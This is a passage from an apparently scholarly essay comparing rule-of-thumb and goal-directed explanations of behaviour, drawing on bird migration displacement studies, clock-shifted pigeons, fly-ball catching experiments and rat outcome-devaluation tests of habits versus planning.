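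The group set out several ways in which the juveniles could have learned their direction. They had been migrating before their capture, probably in flocks with experienced adults, and could have copied those adults. They could also have learned for themselves that flying over land brought food and safety. After their release, they could have followed local starlings or features of the Swiss landscape. Berdahl, Kao and colleagues (2018), in *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture*, favoured the idea that they followed local birds. A juvenile that copies its neighbours would still be using a rule of thumb, but the rule would be to go where the others go.

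Pot and colleagues tested this idea with ring records of starlings from the release areas, including 1,500 Swiss recoveries. Local Swiss starlings headed toward 215° if ringed in autumn and 213° if ringed in the breeding season, compared with 237° for the displaced juveniles. Many of the local birds crossed the Mediterranean to North Africa, but none of the displaced juveniles did. In Spain, the local starlings moved in no common direction, which suggests that they stayed for the winter, whereas the displaced juveniles moved on. Some of the juveniles sent to Switzerland were transported and released with an equal number of adults, and they did not follow those adults either.

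The difference in bearing is weaker evidence than the difference in destination. The displaced juveniles' course was 22° from that of the local autumn birds, but it was also 17° from that of the juveniles released in the Netherlands, so direction alone does not closely match either group. Pot and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the 17° gap arises because the North Sea coast guides birds on the Dutch route. The local autumn sample also covers 1926 to 2014, which includes many years in which Perdeck released no birds. The absence of displaced juveniles from North Africa does not depend on the coastline and is harder to explain by copying.

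NIOO-KNAW, the institute where several of the researchers work, announced in its press release *Migrating starlings are no copycats* that the team had settled the debate. It also said that starlings migrate at night, and asked how one bird could follow another in the dark. Birds can use sound, however. AlphaGalileo's *Songbirds socialize on the wing during migration, new study says* reports an analysis of 18,300 hours of recorded flight calls from songbirds migrating at night. Pot and colleagues know of no such calls in starlings. Their paper is more cautious than the press release, and leaves open whether learning contributes to the juveniles' direction. The team has since corrected the paper, and the data files published with it (2025) come with the same conclusion.

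The new data therefore help test whether the juveniles copied other birds after release, but not what they learned before capture, because every bird in the experiment had already been on the move. Testing the effect of earlier learning would require starlings raised by hand, without any contact with migrating flocks, and released after the local birds had left. Testing the influence of the landscape would require releases in several kinds of terrain. Birds released in Switzerland and Barcelona took similar bearings, which is weak evidence against such an influence.

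Even experiments with hand-raised birds may not settle the question. Researchers took white storks from an eastern population that normally migrates south-east and released them in the west. Those released among the local storks flew south-west with them. Storks released after the locals had left flew further east, as they would if they had inherited a direction, though not quite as far east as expected. When researchers in Latvia repeated the late release, the storks flew south-west.

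The evidence for an inherited direction is better in some songbirds that migrate alone at night. Hand-raised garden warblers in cages change their preferred direction during autumn in line with their species' route. In Sweden, two populations of willow warblers migrate in different directions, and Chernetsov and Utvenko describe work showing that a combination of two genetic regions largely determines which way a bird goes. Starlings could well inherit their direction too, but Perdeck's experiments cannot show that they do.

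### First-time migrants that correct their course

In some species, young birds can correct for displacement, so the division between young birds that follow a direction and adults that head for a goal does not always hold. Young cuckoos cannot learn their migration route from their foster parents. Yet when researchers moved young cuckoos 1,800 km east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia, the birds found their way back to their species' usual route. Young whitethroats, garden warblers and willow warblers also corrected their direction after researchers moved them 1,100 km from Denmark to the Faroe Islands.

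White-crowned sparrows at first appeared to fit Perdeck's pattern. Researchers moved them 3,700 km across the United States and tracked them by radio. The adults headed west-south-west, at 252°, towards their wintering area, while the juveniles kept flying roughly south, at 192°. In *Displacement experiments in night migrating passerines*, Rabøl (2023) objects that the wind had pushed the juveniles off course. After he corrected for it, their headings lay further west than their usual direction, which would mean they partly compensated for the move. The comparison is based on eight adults and nine juveniles.

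Rabøl has argued since the 1960s that young songbirds inherit knowledge of a goal area that shifts along the route as the season passes. He points out that small errors in direction add up, so following a fixed direction from Finland to Spain would scatter a population of robins over perhaps 1,000 by 800 km. In his tally of autumn tests under a natural starry sky, young birds significantly compensated for a displacement in 18 cases and significantly turned the wrong way in four. A split this uneven would be rare if the two outcomes were equally likely. But the tally leaves out tests without a significant result, and includes experiments of his own that had gone unpublished for years.

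A bird that compensates for displacement may not know its final destination. Wolfgang Wiltschko proposed that it might combine its usual direction with a course back towards a place it has already visited. A young cuckoo in Kazan could be heading for the Baltic coast, where it had been before, rather than for an African wintering ground it had never visited. Rabøl tried to separate these explanations by moving birds and then moving them back. His one published experiment of this kind favoured the goal area, but it is weak evidence for such a general claim.

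Chernetsov and Utvenko take the middle position that some first-time migrants lack a complete map but recognize certain conditions along the route, such as a particular magnetic field. They call these conditions beacons.

### A pigeon whose clock is six hours fast

Moving a bird changes almost everything around it, but an experimenter can shift a homing pigeon's internal clock to throw off its sun compass by a known angle without affecting its other means of navigation. Pigeons use the sun as a compass by day, and *Celestial and magnetic cues in experimental conflict* describes how their internal clock compensates for the sun's movement. The sun's bearing changes by an average of 15° an hour, so in the northern hemisphere a bird flying south has the sun on its left in the early morning, ahead of it at noon, and on its right in the evening.

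To shift the clock, experimenters keep pigeons for several days in a room where the lights go on and off six hours early. Suppose they then release a pigeon at noon, with its home due south. The sun is in the south, but the pigeon's clock is at six in the evening, when the sun should be in the west. To fly south at that hour, the pigeon would keep the sun on its right, so it does that and flies east. The error is about 90°, because the sun's bearing shifts by roughly 15° an hour, faster around midday and slower near sunrise and sunset.

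A wrong clock could also mislead a bird about its position. If the sun is at its noon position when the bird's clock is at six in the evening, the bird would conclude that it was a quarter of the way round the world west of home, and it would fly east from every release site. In the example above, both explanations predict the same course, so the experimenter needs a second site, with home due north. There, a pigeon with a misleading compass should fly west, while one that has misjudged its longitude should still fly east. Pigeons' courses change with the direction of home, as the compass explanation predicts. This suggests that a pigeon has one way to determine where home lies and another to turn that into a heading.

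Some birds use the sun compass without heading for any goal. *"Nonsense" orientation in Mallard* (Matthews, 1984) reviews how mallards set off in a fixed direction with no apparent purpose. Homing pigeons have a similar tendency, which can make their homing ability harder to measure. According to Rabøl, a shifted clock turned the mallards by the expected angle on sunny days but had no effect on starry nights. His own eight-hour shifts did not affect redstarts or garden warblers under the stars either. A turn after a clock shift is therefore evidence that a bird is using the sun, but it doesn't show whether the bird is heading for a goal or just flying in a fixed direction.

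Pigeons often turn by less than the predicted angle, especially over ground they know. Landmarks there and the Earth's magnetic field still point the way home, because a shifted clock does not affect them. Both conflict with the direction the birds take from the sun, and the size of their error can indicate how much weight they give each cue.

In a simple model, the sun compass pulls the pigeon 90° off course with weight *w*, while all the other cues pull it straight home with weight 1 − *w*. If the bird flies in the combined direction, its error *θ* satisfies

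tan *θ* = *w*/(1 − *w*)

An error of 45° means the sun has half the weight, an error of 60° means about 63 per cent, and an error of 30° means about 37 per cent. The calculation assumes each bird compromises between the cues. If some pigeons followed the sun and others followed landmarks, the average could be the same even if no bird flew in that direction, so experimenters need individual tracks.

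In 2007, Dora Biro and colleagues fitted GPS loggers to clock-shifted pigeons that had learned particular routes home. The birds could complete these routes by landmarks, but often flew a path parallel to the learned one, offset in the direction expected from the shifted sun compass. Individual birds therefore combine landmarks with the sun compass, at least some of the time.

Giving more weight to familiar landmarks does not show that a pigeon is an optimizer. A pigeon that calculated how reliable each cue was would do this, but so would one with a simple rule such as "trust the sun less when the ground looks familiar". To distinguish these, an experimenter would have to make one cue less reliable over many flights and measure whether the pigeon's reliance on it falls by the amount that a good estimator would choose. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*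 (2026) gives some reason to expect simple rules. It finds that when an experienced and a naïve pigeon fly together, their choice of route fits plain averaging, rather than strategies that favour the bird with the better route.

### Songbirds in another place's magnetic field

To simulate a displacement, experimenters put a songbird in a cage surrounded by electric coils that reproduce the magnetic field of another place. The field varies from place to place in strength, dip angle and declination, which is the angle between magnetic and geographic north. During migration, a caged bird hops in the direction it wants to fly, so experimenters can compare its preferred direction before and after they change the field. The air, smells and stars are still those of the real location, so this method also creates a conflict between cues.

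Dmitry Kishkinev and colleagues reported in 2021 that Eurasian reed warblers exposed to the magnetic field of a place outside their normal range turned towards their migration route, as if they were there. They did so only when all parts of the field changed, not when declination alone changed. In 2024, Florian Packmor and colleagues changed the dip angle and declination but not the field's strength, and reed warblers again turned in the direction that would correct for the simulated move.

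Earlier tests that changed only declination had mostly found no compensation. Across three papers, Rabøl counts one sample out of five in which birds compensated for the simulated move. That sample is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 result. In Rabøl's own tests, birds compensated in one spring experiment but not in two autumn ones. Differences in species, age and season may explain some of the disagreement, but with so few samples they could be made to fit almost any pattern.

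Several other experiments changed what young birds did without showing that the birds knew where they were. Young thrush nightingales from Sweden put on more fat in the magnetic field of northern Egypt, where they would be about to cross the Sahara. The same research group repeated the experiment in two trials of eight birds each. The Egyptian field increased fattening in early August, but birds tested later in the month put on more fat whichever field they were in. In a similar experiment, however, northern wheatears gained less fuel in fields that simulated progress along their route.

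Experimenters kept garden warblers for two days in a horizontal magnetic field like the one at the magnetic equator, where a compass based on the dip angle cannot tell north from south. Afterwards, the mean preferred direction of 50 birds was 353°, almost due north, compared with 169° for 32 controls. This reversal would keep a wild warbler flying south once it had crossed the equator. Individual birds varied widely, though, and the two groups scored 0.40 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. A later experiment found no such reversal in marsh warblers or spotted flycatchers.

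Each of these responses could come from a rule that links a magnetic cue to an action, such as "eat more in this field". Such a rule is useful at one point on the route, but a bird with only that rule could not use it to find its way back there from elsewhere. The reed warblers' response is stronger evidence of navigation because the field was outside their normal range, so they could not have learned or inherited a response to that exact place from birds that passed through it. Chernetsov and Utvenko note that independent research groups have often not verified the findings on magnetic cues in young migrants.

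### Returning to a goal without choosing it

A bird that corrects its course after being moved to unfamiliar ground must have some representation of where it is relative to its goal, but that representation can be quite simple. The bird might, for example, remember the strength and dip angle of the magnetic field at its destination and fly so as to reduce the difference between those values and the ones it senses. This would bring it back from many places without needing a detailed map or comparing possible destinations.

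To optimize internally, a bird would have to weigh the value of each destination against the effort of reaching it. The adult starlings released in Barcelona had such a choice, because they were close to a good wintering area and would have had to fly roughly 1,000 km to return to northern France or southern England. At least some of them still set off to the north-west. They might have been following a rule to return to last year's winter home, or have judged that a familiar place was worth the journey. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to make the old wintering ground worse, let the birds find out, and then see whether they still flew back to it.

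## Fielders catching balls whose flight is altered

A baseball outfielder running to catch a high fly ball may reach the right place without working out where that place is, as a bird may when it heads for a remembered magnetic field. Outfielders have about three seconds to get under the ball and are typically unaware of how they do it.

On one account, fielders use an internal model of how balls fly to predict the landing point from the early part of the flight, then run to it. The rival accounts replace the prediction with a visual rule. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed that fielders run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant speed, which psychologists call optical acceleration cancellation. In 1995 Michael McBeath and two colleagues proposed that fielders run so that the image follows a straight line, called a linear optical trajectory. Neither rule requires the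 fielder to know where the ball will land. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe an even simpler rule for when the ball is already high and coming straight at the player, in which the player runs so that the angle of gaze stays the same. Bats, birds, fish and insects also hold a constant angle to what they chase.

### Why the constant-speed rule leads to the ball

If a sheet of glass stood upright one metre in front of the fielder's eyes, the fielder would see the ball through a point tan *α* metres above eye level, where *α* is the angle of gaze above the horizontal. Tan *α* equals the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

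Without air resistance, a ball that stays up for *T* seconds has a height of ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the ball comes straight towards the fielder, who runs at the one steady speed that gets them to the landing point at the same moment as the ball. The gap then closes at a steady rate *c*, so it is *c*(*T* − *t*). Dividing the height by the gap gives

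tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *c*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/2*c*

The image therefore rises up the glass at a constant speed. The table is for a ball that starts 80 m away and stays in the air for four seconds. The last three columns give the height of the image on the glass.

| Time | Ball's height | Lands 10 m in front, fielder stands still | Lands 10 m in front, fielder runs in at 2.5 m/s | Lands 10 m behind, fielder stands still |
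|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14.7 m | 23.5 cm | 24.5 cm | 25.6 cm |
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 43.6 cm | 49.0 cm | 56.0 cm |
| 3 s | 14.7 m | 53.5 cm | 73.5 cm | 117.6 cm |

If the ball's image slows down, the ball will land in front of the fielder, who should run in. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should back up. When the ball falls back to eye level, its height above the eye is zero. If its image is still high on the glass at that moment, its distance from the fielder must also be zero, so the ball has reached the fielder.

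That last step does not depend on the shape of the flight, so a fielder can use the rule on a ball slowed by the air, but must change speed on the way. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite research in which fielders kept to the rule even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer note that, in real air, a fielder who follows the rule misses some balls that could have been caught by sprinting to the landing point.

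Most balls also travel sideways. McLeod, Reed and Dienes extended Chapman's idea by adding a separate rule for how fast the fielder's gaze turns left or right. McBeath's rule links the two directions, since the image follows a straight line only if its upward and sideways movements stay in proportion.

### Changing the ball in mid-flight

By the same algebra, a fielder who predicted the landing point and ran there at a steady speed, arriving with the ball, would also see a steadily rising image. Ordinary catches therefore cannot show whether fielders predict the landing point or follow the Chapman strategy. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* lists several studies in which catchers adjusted their speed so that the image hardly accelerated, but this could be a by-product of good timing. Fielders tend to run in a slight curve, which is evidence against picking a spot and running straight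 to it, but not against repeatedly revising the prediction. Zaal and Michaels (2003) argued that only direct manipulation of what the catcher sees can show that the catcher uses it.

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, producing physically impossible paths. Eight university baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and ran freely after the virtual ball in a space about 12 m square, while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves.

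Fielders who had settled on a landing point from the early flight should have kept running toward it, at least at first. Under the constant-speed rule, they should have changed their forward or backward running as the ball's image sped up or slowed down. A separate rule governs sideways running in that account, so a purely vertical change should not have affected it. Under the straight-line rule, a vertical change should have affected sideways running too.

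The players' movements fitted the constant-speed rule and conflicted with the other two accounts. Brown University (2010), where the team did the work, quotes Warren as saying that fielders don't need "a lot of heavy computation in their heads". The team concluded that vision guides the running "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory" (quoted in Dennis, 2010, *Mystified by the ability to catch a fly ball?*).

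Fielders may have an internal model even if catching these balls doesn't require one. The result is strong evidence that they don't look once, predict where the ball will land, and commit to that spot. But a fielder who kept watching and updated the prediction several times a second would also change course when the ball did. To distinguish that fielder from one following a rule of thumb, an experimenter needs to know how a wrong prediction would affect the way the fielder runs.

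### An optimizer that runs like a rule-follower

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, accept that fielders run as the visual rules describe, but argue that an optimizer would run that way too. They simulated a fielder that does the calculations the rules were supposed to make unnecessary. It estimates the ball's position and velocity and how uncertain that estimate is, predicts the rest of the flight, and chooses the movements with the lowest expected cost. It takes the first step, then looks again and replans. The cost combines the expected final distance from the ball, the uncertainty at the end and along the way, and the energy spent.

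The simulated fielder also has human limits. It sees the ball less precisely when the ball is further from the centre of its gaze, and it runs more slowly backwards than forwards. The researchers based its speeds on Usain Bolt's sprint data and the records for backwards running. They could also delay what it sees to mimic reaction time.

They then recreated a setting from McLeod's experiments with people, in which a ball flew 15 m in three seconds and the catcher started about 6 m from where it would land. The simulated fielder ran in a curve, as people do. The tangent of its gaze angle rose steadily, and the image of the ball followed a straight line. Its movements fit these rules about as precisely as the human catchers' had, although nobody had programmed the rules into it. If the ball's flight is uncertain, predictions far ahead are little better than guesses, so the best plan is to keep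 watching and adjust.

An optimizer with limited sight and unreliable predictions can run in a way that fits a visual rule, so such running is not evidence against this kind of optimization. It isn't evidence for optimization either, because a player could follow a simple rule that years of practice have tuned to the same result. Biologists similarly analyse an evolved rule as the best available to an animal with limited senses.

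The result also depends on the penalties in the fielder's objective. The penalty for uncertainty along the way rewards the fielder for keeping the ball in view, which the visual rules also require. Belousov and colleagues had to add this term explicitly because of the way their fielder replans, and they show no simulations without it. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) shows the same dependence in a simpler problem with an exact solution. A pursuer chasing a target that moves at constant velocity does best to head for the predicted meeting point. If being far from the target along the way is penalized, the best policy shifts towards chasing the target's current position.

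### When running to a predicted point is better

In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. A fielder can't keep the ball's image rising at constant speed without looking at it. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* recounts that three writers in *Science* argued in 1995 that Mays and other skilled outfielders predict the catching point from the first part of the flight. Brown University replies that the catch is famous because fielders rarely do this, and that Mays may have been lucky.

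When the ball will land too far behind Belousov's simulated fielder for it to reach by running backwards, the fielder turns away, sprints, and looks round again when it is close to the landing point. None of the visual rules describes this catch, even in the final moments when the fielder is watching the ball again.

The reliability of predictions compared with what the fielder can see also matters, as does the length of the reaction delay compared with the flight. Belousov and colleagues varied both for a fielder that started about 14 m from the landing point of a three-second ball. When predictions were reliable and delays long, it turned towards the predicted point and ran there as fast as it could. When predictions were unreliable, it alternated between sprinting and looking. When the delay was long and the flight very erratic, it missed.

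An outfielder's delay of about 200 milliseconds is small compared with a ball's flight of three seconds. The catcher crouching behind the batter has only a fraction of a second, so on this analysis he should rely on prediction. Batters have similarly little time. *Predictive and prospective control strategies of elite batters during interception tasks* (2026) cites evidence that cricket batters look ahead to where they expect the ball to bounce, then go back to tracking it.

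The boundaries between these strategies come from simulations, averaged over ten runs at each setting. A direct test on people could delay a headset's display or make the ball's flight erratic, each by a known amount, and check whether runners switch strategies at the predicted boundaries. The experimenter would have to measure each runner's eyesight, reaction time and speed beforehand, because otherwise the model's penalties and limits could be adjusted until almost any running looked optimal. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) propose inferring a person's penalties and uncertainties from behaviour. This would help only if the estimates predicted catches not used to make them.

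### Hiding the ball

Later experiments have interrupted catchers' vision or changed gravity. When the ball is out of sight, a visual rule has no input, so the catcher must rely on memory or prediction.

In *Catching What We Can't See* (2012), people used a mouse to move an on-screen outfielder under a ball. In some sessions the ball vanished before it landed, and on some flights it moved as if gravity had increased or disappeared. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, a later review, reports that people relied mostly on prediction when the ball was hidden. Those who had never seen the altered flights made the errors expected from assuming normal gravity, while those who had already watched them in full view relied on that experience. When the ball was visible, people seemed to combine prediction with continuous correction.

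Treviño, Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception*, had people use a joystick-controlled cursor to chase a dot that turned in a random direction every half second. For 20 of the 53 participants, either the dot or the cursor disappeared once the two were close. Hiding the cursor made little difference, which suggests that people keep track of their own position without seeing it. Hiding the dot made their movements less aligned with where it was going. They may still have been predicting, since a prediction about a target that turns at random quickly goes out of date. The measure is also rather loose, because it compares the distance to the dot's current position with the distance to its position about 1.7 seconds later, by which time the dot has turned at least three times.

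The other 33 participants chased dots at six speeds. Within single trials, they shifted between leading the dot and trailing it, and how they shifted depended on speed. This agrees with Belousov's general claim that the balance between prediction and reaction changes with time pressure, though moving a joystick is very different from running.

### Altered gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, looked for errors that would distinguish a fielder who keeps predicting from one who follows a visual rule. The data came from eleven people, who wore headsets and ran to catch a virtual football that started 40 m away and landed 3 m in front of, behind or to the side of where they stood. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker, and the ball's size varied by the same percentages. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants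 pressed a button when they thought it had come back to eye level.

The researchers' model starts from the fact that a ball of known size looks smaller the further away it is. If the ball has diameter *s* and takes up an angle *θ* in view, its distance is about *s*/*θ*. If the angle of gaze starts to rise at a rate *ω*, the ball's upward speed is *sω*/*θ*, and the time until it returns to eye level is

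2*sω*/(*gθ*)

That time gives the landing point, and the model keeps updating both as the fielder runs.

Under stronger gravity, a ball must leave the ground faster to stay up for the same time. A fielder who partly assumes normal gravity should take the faster rise to mean a longer flight, expect the ball to carry further, and drift backward whether it will land in front of them or behind. A fielder who follows the constant-speed rule should instead run in harder for short balls and back harder for long ones, because stronger gravity exaggerates the slowing or speeding of the ball's image.

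The participants drifted away from the ball in both cases, as the predictive model implied. In the best fit, normal gravity had a weight of 0.192 and the simulated gravity had the rest. With gravity 10 per cent stronger, this makes the expected flight time about 1.8 per cent too long, or 0.06 seconds in a flight of 3.5 seconds. The ball covers roughly 0.7 m in that time, which matters to someone with only 3 m to run. The constant-speed rule could not reproduce the pattern even when Aguado and López-Moliner let some of its settings vary with gravity.

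The direction of these errors is better evidence than the overall fit, because both models matched the runners' speeds closely. The predictive model accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation and the rule for 94 to 96 per cent. One weakness is that the participants' timing of the hidden ball implied a much larger weight for normal gravity, around 0.5, than their running did. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on prior knowledge once they can no longer see the ball. This is plausible, but it means one fixed weight does not explain both results.

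They also say that without altered gravity their model and the constant-speed rule are nearly impossible to tell apart, and that this applies to Fink's experiment. That is probably true of Fink's ordinary flights. But the flights that counted against prediction were those in which the ball's vertical motion changed in mid-flight, which is in effect altered gravity. Running the new model on those flights would be a fair test of it.

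Even if people predict the landing point, they may not be optimizing. Aguado and López-Moliner's model uses a few visual quantities and two constants to calculate the distance to the landing point and the time left, then adjusts the runner's speed to match. Because it never compares one course of action with another, it is a rule of thumb that includes a prediction. Belousov's simulated fielder does compare possible courses of action, and for an ordinary fly ball it runs as Chapman's rule describes.

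## Rats pressing a lever for food that has lost its value

Experimenters can use revaluation, as with the crisps and chocolate, to find out whether a hungry rat presses a lever to get the food or because pressing was rewarded before. Nobody could run this test on the starlings' wintering grounds.

In the procedure, called outcome devaluation, the experimenter first trains the rat to press a lever for a particular food, such as sucrose pellets. Next, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or by letting it eat until it wants no more. The rat then goes back to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses without delivering any food.

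Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson first reported the effect in 1981. They compared rats that became ill after eating the pellets with rats that had the same pellets and the same illness at separate times. The rats that could connect the illness with the pellets ate fewer pellets and pressed the lever less when they returned to it. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

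### Why the test withholds the food

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from reward, has two explanations for why the rat presses the lever. In model-free learning, the rat stores a value for pressing, built up from past reward, and does not consider what pressing produces. In model-based planning, it works out the value from its knowledge that pressing brings pellets and from what pellets are now worth to it. When the pellets lose their appeal away from the lever, the planned value falls at once, but the stored value does not change because the rat has not pressed since.

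As with the chocolate button, delivering the food during the test would let the stored value adjust to the food's new worth. Suppose the stored value starts at 1, a spoiled pellet is worth 0, and each pellet moves the stored value a fifth of the way towards the pellet's worth. The stored value falls to 0.8 after one spoiled pellet and to 0.33 after five. If no food comes, it also falls, but equally for rats whose pellets were spoiled and rats whose pellets were not. Any difference between the groups must then come from what the rats already know about the pellets.

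During this food-free testing, which psychologists call extinction, all the rats eventually stop pressing, so the gap between the groups tends to shrink. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that a researcher's choice of how many minutes to analyse can bias the result.

If the rats with spoiled pellets press less, they must have connected the lever with the food and the food with its current worth. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. If they press as much as the others, the experimenter has to check that the food lost its appeal. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, some rats that had received amphetamine kept pressing for food that had been paired with illness, even though they had gone off it. Whether or not they had received the drug, rats with spoiled food visited the food tray at only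 39 per cent of their earlier rate, compared with 109 per cent for rats whose food was still good. The rats with spoiled food also pressed less when presses earned food again.

A rat may also need to learn what a food is worth to it in a new state, such as being well fed. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained while hungry and tested while well fed cut their pressing only if they had previously eaten the pellets while well fed. A rat without that experience might keep pressing because it still expects the pellets to be as good as they were when it was hungry.

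### From 100 rewarded presses to 500

In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had kept their value. This result became the basis of a simple account in which an action starts out goal-directed and, with repetition, becomes a habit that the surroundings trigger directly.

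Experiments described by Watson and colleagues support the idea of two systems. Disabling the inner upper part of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, makes rats keep pressing for food that has lost its value, and disabling the outer upper part makes habitual pressing depend on the food's value again.

A companion test, contingency degradation, breaks the link between pressing and food without changing the food's value. Suppose each press has a 1-in-20 chance of earning a pellet, and no food comes without a press. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets with a 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. Pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that presses to obtain food should slow down, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. In a harsher version, pressing prevents food from arriving.

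The food must keep arriving in this test, so even a rat with only stored values can gradually learn that it gets just as much without pressing. Free food can also reduce pressing by keeping the rat busy eating. An experimenter can control for this by training the rat on two levers, each with a different food, and giving away only one of the foods. Pressing should then fall more on the lever whose food is free.

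### Starting from the opposite arm

The question of what a trained rat has learned goes back to a dispute between the psychologists Edward Tolman and Clark Hull. Tolman thought that rats learn where things are, while Hull thought they learn responses to stimuli. A maze shaped like a plus sign can test which a rat has learned. The experimenter trains the rat to turn left from the south arm to reach food in the west arm, then starts it in the north arm. If the rat has learned a response, it turns left again and ends up in the east arm, but if it has learned where the food is, it turns right into the west arm.

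Mark Packard and James McGaugh ran this test in 1996, on days 8 and 16 of the experiment. On day 8 most rats went to the place, and by day 16 most repeated the turn, much like Adams's rats after long training. When the researchers used a local anaesthetic on day 16 to silence the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, the rats went to the place again. The extra training had therefore not erased what the rats knew about the food's location.

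The order can differ in other mazes. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, concludes from decades of such experiments that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, what the rat can see around the maze, and how aroused it is.

The maze experiment displaces the rat, and it has the same limit as Perdeck's experiment with starlings. A rat that heads for the west arm might be walking towards a window. The food also keeps its value throughout, so the maze cannot show whether the rat turns because it wants the food.

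### Storing where each state leads

A subject can pass the devaluation test without planning step by step. It could store, for each state it might be in, how often it can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. This store is called the successor representation. To value a state, the subject multiplies each expected number of visits by what the visited state is now worth, and adds up the results:

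*V*(*s*) = *M*(*s*, *s*₁)*R*(*s*₁) + *M*(*s*, *s*₂)*R*(*s*₂) + …

*M* is the stored forecast and *R* is the current reward. A rat with such a forecast has learned that pressing the lever leads to pellets. When the pellets lose their value, *R* drops, and so does the value of pressing.

The forecast goes wrong when the connections between states change. Suppose room A leads to C and then to E, which gives a reward of 10, while room B leads to D and then to F, which gives a reward of 1. After learning this, a person starts several times from C and D, never from A or B, and finds either that the rewards have swapped, so that E gives 1 and F gives 10, or that the connections have swapped, so that C leads to F and D leads to E. In both cases B is now the better start. The table shows the value each mechanism would assign to A and B, ignoring the discount for later visits.

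| Mechanism | After the rewards swap | After the connections swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | A 10, B 1 | A 10, B 1 |
| Successor representation | A 1, B 10 | A 10, B 1 |
| Model-based planning | A 1, B 10 | A 1, B 10 |

The successor representation fails in the right-hand column because its forecast for A is still "E", and only a new trip from A would correct it.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on both kinds of change. In the first experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. They watched sequences of images that ended in rewards, then saw changed sequences that began from the middle images, and then rated the starting images again. Their preferences shifted towards the better start after both changes, but they shifted more, and people answered faster, when the rewards had swapped than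 when the connections had. In control games where nothing changed, their preferences stayed the same.

None of the three mechanisms alone predicts this result. Model-free learners should not have shifted, planners should have shifted equally in both conditions, and people with only a stored forecast should have ignored the swapped connections. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine the forecast with some planning, and this combination would also explain the slower answers.

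A planner that is slow to learn new connections would produce a similar pattern. In one condition of the second experiment, where people chose routes through the rooms of a castle, only the rewards changed, but the best route now ran through a final room that people had learned to avoid. People adapted less well to this change than to an ordinary change of rewards. The forecast account predicts this because a forecast built up on the old route leaves that room out. The result helps to rule out the slow planner, which had no new connection to learn. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* uses the same kinds of change and simulates the slow planner as a competing model, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for connections.

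Even a clear drop in pressing after devaluation is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because it shows that the rat's choice depends on the food's current value but not how that value affects the choice.

### When longer training does not produce a habit

Adams's result depends heavily on the training schedule. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the wait averages ten seconds, pressing twice a second earns hardly more than pressing once a second. Rats trained on interval schedules become insensitive to devaluation sooner, perhaps because pressing faster barely changes how much food they get.

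The number of rewarded presses does not by itself determine whether a rat is sensitive to devaluation. Rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule. On average, they were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although some became less sensitive and others more. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, and the 13 rats were sensitive after one session but insensitive by the sixth. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a form of learning in which behavior is insensitive to devaluation at first, the reverse of the usual order.

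How experimenters devalue the food also matters. Watson and colleagues note that researchers looking for habits mostly pair the food with illness. Another method, feeding the rat until it is full, changes how the rat feels during the test, and this unfamiliar state may itself bring back goal-directed control.

A rat trained on one lever might press less after its food is spoiled because the whole box now reminds it of bad pellets. Researchers can avoid this by training the rat on two levers that deliver different foods and spoiling only one food, since the box is the same for both. But according to Watson and colleagues, rats trained with two actions and two foods don't develop habits. The design that gives the clearest evidence of goal-directed behaviour therefore seems to prevent the habits it is meant to be compared with.

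### Five attempts to give people a habit

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people also become insensitive to devaluation with training. Thirty-one people pressed keys for two snacks while in a brain scanner, for either one day or three days, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The group that trained for three days kept pressing for that snack.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016. The last two attempts closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

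| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Method of devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | Unplugging the electrodes on one wrist |
| Avoiding loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Taking out one earphone |
| Winning coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | Making some coins cost points |
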